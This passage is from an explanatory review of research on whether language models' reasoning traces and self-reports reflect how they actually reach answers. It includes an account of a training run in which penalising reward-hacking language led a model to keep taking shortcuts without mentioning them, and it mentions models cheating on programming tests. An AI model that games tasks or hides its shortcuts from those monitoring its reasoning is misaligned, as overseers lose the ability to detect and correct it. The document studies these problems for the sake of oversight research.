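| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.688 to 0.878 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe worked best on the two tasks where the trace hardly improved accuracy, and worst on logical deduction, where the models seem to work out more of the answer as they write. On anachronisms, the models got about a fifth of the questions wrong even with a trace, so a probe that only detected the correct answer couldn't have predicted the models' answers so well.

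As with other probes, this success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Removing the trace gives better evidence that the answer is already settled. For questions the models had answered correctly, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The larger exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% changed.

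Instead substituting a trace that contained a mistake changed more answers. On anachronisms, more than half of the answers changed in every model. So a model that doesn't need its trace may still follow a misleading one. If editing a trace changes the answer, that shows only that the text can affect the answer.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction while they wrote. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw to be implausible. With steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the model wrote true statements and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. So a fluent argument for an answer is weak evidence that the model worked through the argument before settling on the answer.

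The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have influenced some answers directly without changing an earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues also think the direction represents general ideas such as "implausible" rather than the answer itself. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

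The task about acceptable behaviour is closest to the moral consistency tests. If those tests resemble it, a smaller model that writes a paragraph about harm and fairness before answering "1" may often be explaining a verdict that was already available.

### Through the trace or around it

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines three properties that a faithful trace should have. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer.

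- The trace is sufficient if someone who reads it can tell what the answer will be, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

They measure the last two by blocking attention inside the model. If the answer can't attend to the prompt, it can depend only on the trace, and if it can't attend to the trace, it can depend only on the prompt. The probabilities of "1" below are invented to show how the three relations would differ.

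| Relation of trace to answer | Nothing blocked | Prompt blocked | Trace blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step that produces the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Partial record | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Justification | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Jia and colleagues compare the columns with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. For the first row, the effect of blocking the trace is

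$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The value for the last row is 0 because the model would have given the same answer without reading its own reasons. The middle row fails on completeness because blocking the prompt there gives a divergence of about 0.23, so some of the prompt's influence bypasses the trace.

The model still reads the prompt while it writes the trace, so the hidden states of the trace's tokens could carry a hint that the words never mention. The method could then score the trace as complete even though a human reader would miss the hint.

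To check their measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models difficult science questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3% of the time. A good measure should therefore rate Qwen's traces as more faithful. The divergence for blocking the trace ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the trace, ranked them correctly. With only two models, though, a useless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

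A trace can also misrepresent how its own steps depend on each other. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) maps which earlier steps are presented as support for each step, then measures which ones the model relies on when it writes that step. Suppose the model writes a step with probability 0.8 after seeing all the earlier steps, 0.4 after seeing only the stated support, and 0.1 after seeing none of them. The earlier steps raise the log-probability by $\ln 8$ in total. The stated support accounts for $\ln 4$ of this and the other steps for $\ln 2$, so a third of the step's dependence on earlier steps is unstated.

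Across mathematical and multi-step factual questions, answers with more hidden dependence were more uncertain, but hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A tester therefore can't treat a right answer as a sign that the trace is faithful, and most preference questions have no right answer.

### Swapping two values in a written ranking

These tests suggest an experiment for consistency results. Suppose a model's trace ranks seven values from most to least important: care, fairness, honesty, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The tester makes 21 copies of the conversation up to that point, one for each pair of values. In each copy, the model must immediately choose between two equally severe situations, each violating a different value in the pair. Suppose all 21 choices match the ranking. The tester then swaps fairness and loyalty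 throughout the trace, including in the stated reasons, and presents the choices again.

If the model follows the edited ranking, exactly five choices should change:

- fairness against loyalty
- fairness against honesty
- fairness against liberty
- loyalty against honesty
- loyalty against liberty

The other 16 should stay the same. For example, care is still above both swapped values, and sanctity is still below both. In general, swapping the values at ranks $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, reverses $2(j - i) - 1$ pairs. Swapping neighbours changes only one choice, which could easily happen by chance, while swapping the top and bottom values changes 11.

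| Required changes (of 5) | Other changes (of 16) | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The model applies the written ranking |
| 0 | 0 | The choices don't depend on the order in the text |
| 1, fairness against loyalty | 0 | The model uses a direct comparison of those two values, not the whole list |
| 3 | 0 | The written ranking competes with some other influence |
| 3 | 6 | The edit disrupted the answers in general |

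The perfect result would be hard to explain as noise. If five of the 21 choices changed at random, the chance that they would be the required five is 1 in 20,349. A tester would still need a control that rewords the trace but keeps the ranking, to see how many choices change from rewording alone. The tester should also present each pair in both orders.

But even a perfect result would show only that the model *can* follow a written ranking, and most capable models can follow a list they are given. As with the misleading traces in Cox and colleagues' study, the text might override a preference that the model would otherwise have used. The tester should therefore also remove the trace. If the 21 choices stay the same, the model didn't need to write the ranking down. If they become cyclic, the written ranking probably made them consistent. That would also explain why most of the models that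 Ajayi and colleagues tested became more coherent with reasoning.

The opposite result, no change at all, also has more than one explanation. The model might have fixed its ranking before it wrote the trace. Or, when given two concrete situations, it might compare how much harm each one does without using the seven values. Probing for the fitted utilities before the trace begins could help distinguish these explanations.

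An edited trace may also differ from what the model would normally write. To avoid this, a researcher could sample many unedited traces and compare those that rank loyalty above fairness with those that do the reverse. But whatever led the model to write a different ranking might also have affected its choices directly. A result would be much more convincing if both methods produced it.

If the written ranking produces the choices, then choices within a single conversation will almost automatically be transitive, because one list orders all seven values. Most consistency tests are harder to pass because they present each pair in a new conversation, with a new trace. If the choices still fit one ranking, something outside the traces keeps that ranking stable, and editing the traces can't identify what it is.

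### When training penalizes what a model writes

How much a trace reveals can also change during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model's reasoning contained words related to hacking. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

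The 61% is based on word counts, so it probably overstates how many shortcuts went unmentioned. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in training and their number also grew by 26%. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. The number mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, while the number unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. On these assumptions, the 61% mostly reflects the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

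This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Something similar could happen with preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied different values for lives in different countries. If a developer penalized references to nationality in the reasoning traces, those references might disappear while the choices stayed the same. A tester who read only the traces would conclude that the training had worked.

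Reading a trace closely often fails to show whether it is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the faithfulness of five sets of traces from a Qwen3 model. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used the model's hidden states, tracked through the layers and over the course of the trace, did better, averaging 0.749, but still made many errors.

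Jia and colleagues tried to improve reasoning traces without rewarding or penalizing particular words. During training, they limited how much the model could learn direct routes from prompt to answer. One method leaves the model's normal computation unchanged but stops the learning signal from passing through the attention links between answer and prompt. They report that their methods made traces more likely to reveal when models used hints in arithmetic or cheated on programming tests. This is a promising alternative to penalizing text, but they tested it only on models with at most 12 billion parameters and on shortcuts that they had set up or anticipated.

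### Asking a model for its reasons

A self-report is a model's answer when asked why it made a choice or how it generally chooses. A self-report given after a choice can't have helped produce that choice. It can still be accurate, but only if the model has some information about what produced the choice.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether models could name the attribute that drove a decision. Models from four families had to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. Every pair involved a trade-off. The models gave their choice and the attribute that mattered most, for example "A. Safety."

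The researchers used 400 problems to fit a weight $\beta_f$ for each attribute $f$. If $d_f$ is the difference between A and B on that attribute, in steps from low to high, the fitted model is

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.5 for adherence and 0.3 for durability, and $\beta_0$ is 0. Drug A is one step better on efficacy and adherence, and one step worse on safety and durability. The sum is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 67%. Freedman and Toni would call efficacy the driver, because it contributes most to the predicted choice.

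On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the language model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software without reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policies with reasoning. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

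Part of the disagreement comes from errors in the formula. When it predicts the wrong choice, its driver favours the option that the model rejected, and a model will rarely give that as its reason. If it never does, these cases account for about half of the mismatches. In the 80.4% of cases that the formula predicts correctly, the model would then have named the driver about 76% of the time. The driver is also part of an as-if representation, so a mismatch could mean that the self-report is right and the formula is wrong. Freedman and Toni acknowledge that the formula doesn't give direct access to the truth.

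Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model known preferences. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights, then asked the models what weights they used. The reports were fairly accurate. Further training on accurate reports improved them, including for decisions that training didn't cover.

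A model's self-report can be wrong when the model has learned a standard explanation separately from the skill itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

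That description gives a correct way to add, and the model could have learned it from the many explanations people have written. If the model had written out the same steps in a trace *before* answering, they might have produced the answer. Similarly, a model that says it made a moral choice by weighing care against loyalty could be repeating how people explain such choices.

### Limited introspection, and training it

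Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to be consistent across related answers, and that accurate self-description is one form of this consistency. A model that predicts it would refuse one request but not another should refuse only the first. Such training would make self-reports more useful, but comparing a model's self-description with its behaviour is another structural consistency test. As in the belief-action tests, a match wouldn't show that one internal state drives both.

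A stricter test of introspection is whether a model can report facts about itself that others can't learn from its behaviour. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models to predict the same responses. Each model predicted its own responses better than another model did, which suggests some privileged access to information about itself. The result held for simple properties of short responses but not for more complex tasks.

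Lindsey (2025) tested access to internal states more directly by adding a direction that represented a concept to a model's activations, then asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. Some of its reports therefore depended on its internal state. However, detecting an injected concept is a different task from explaining an ordinary choice.

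Training may extend this ability. Pres and colleagues describe work by Li and others that trains models to explain their own computations, for instance by predicting how activation patching would change an answer. The results of real patching experiments provide the correct answers. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. A researcher could ask a model trained this way whether it compares a stored value for each option. The researcher would still need to check the reply by intervening on the network, but the reply could suggest which interventions to try first.
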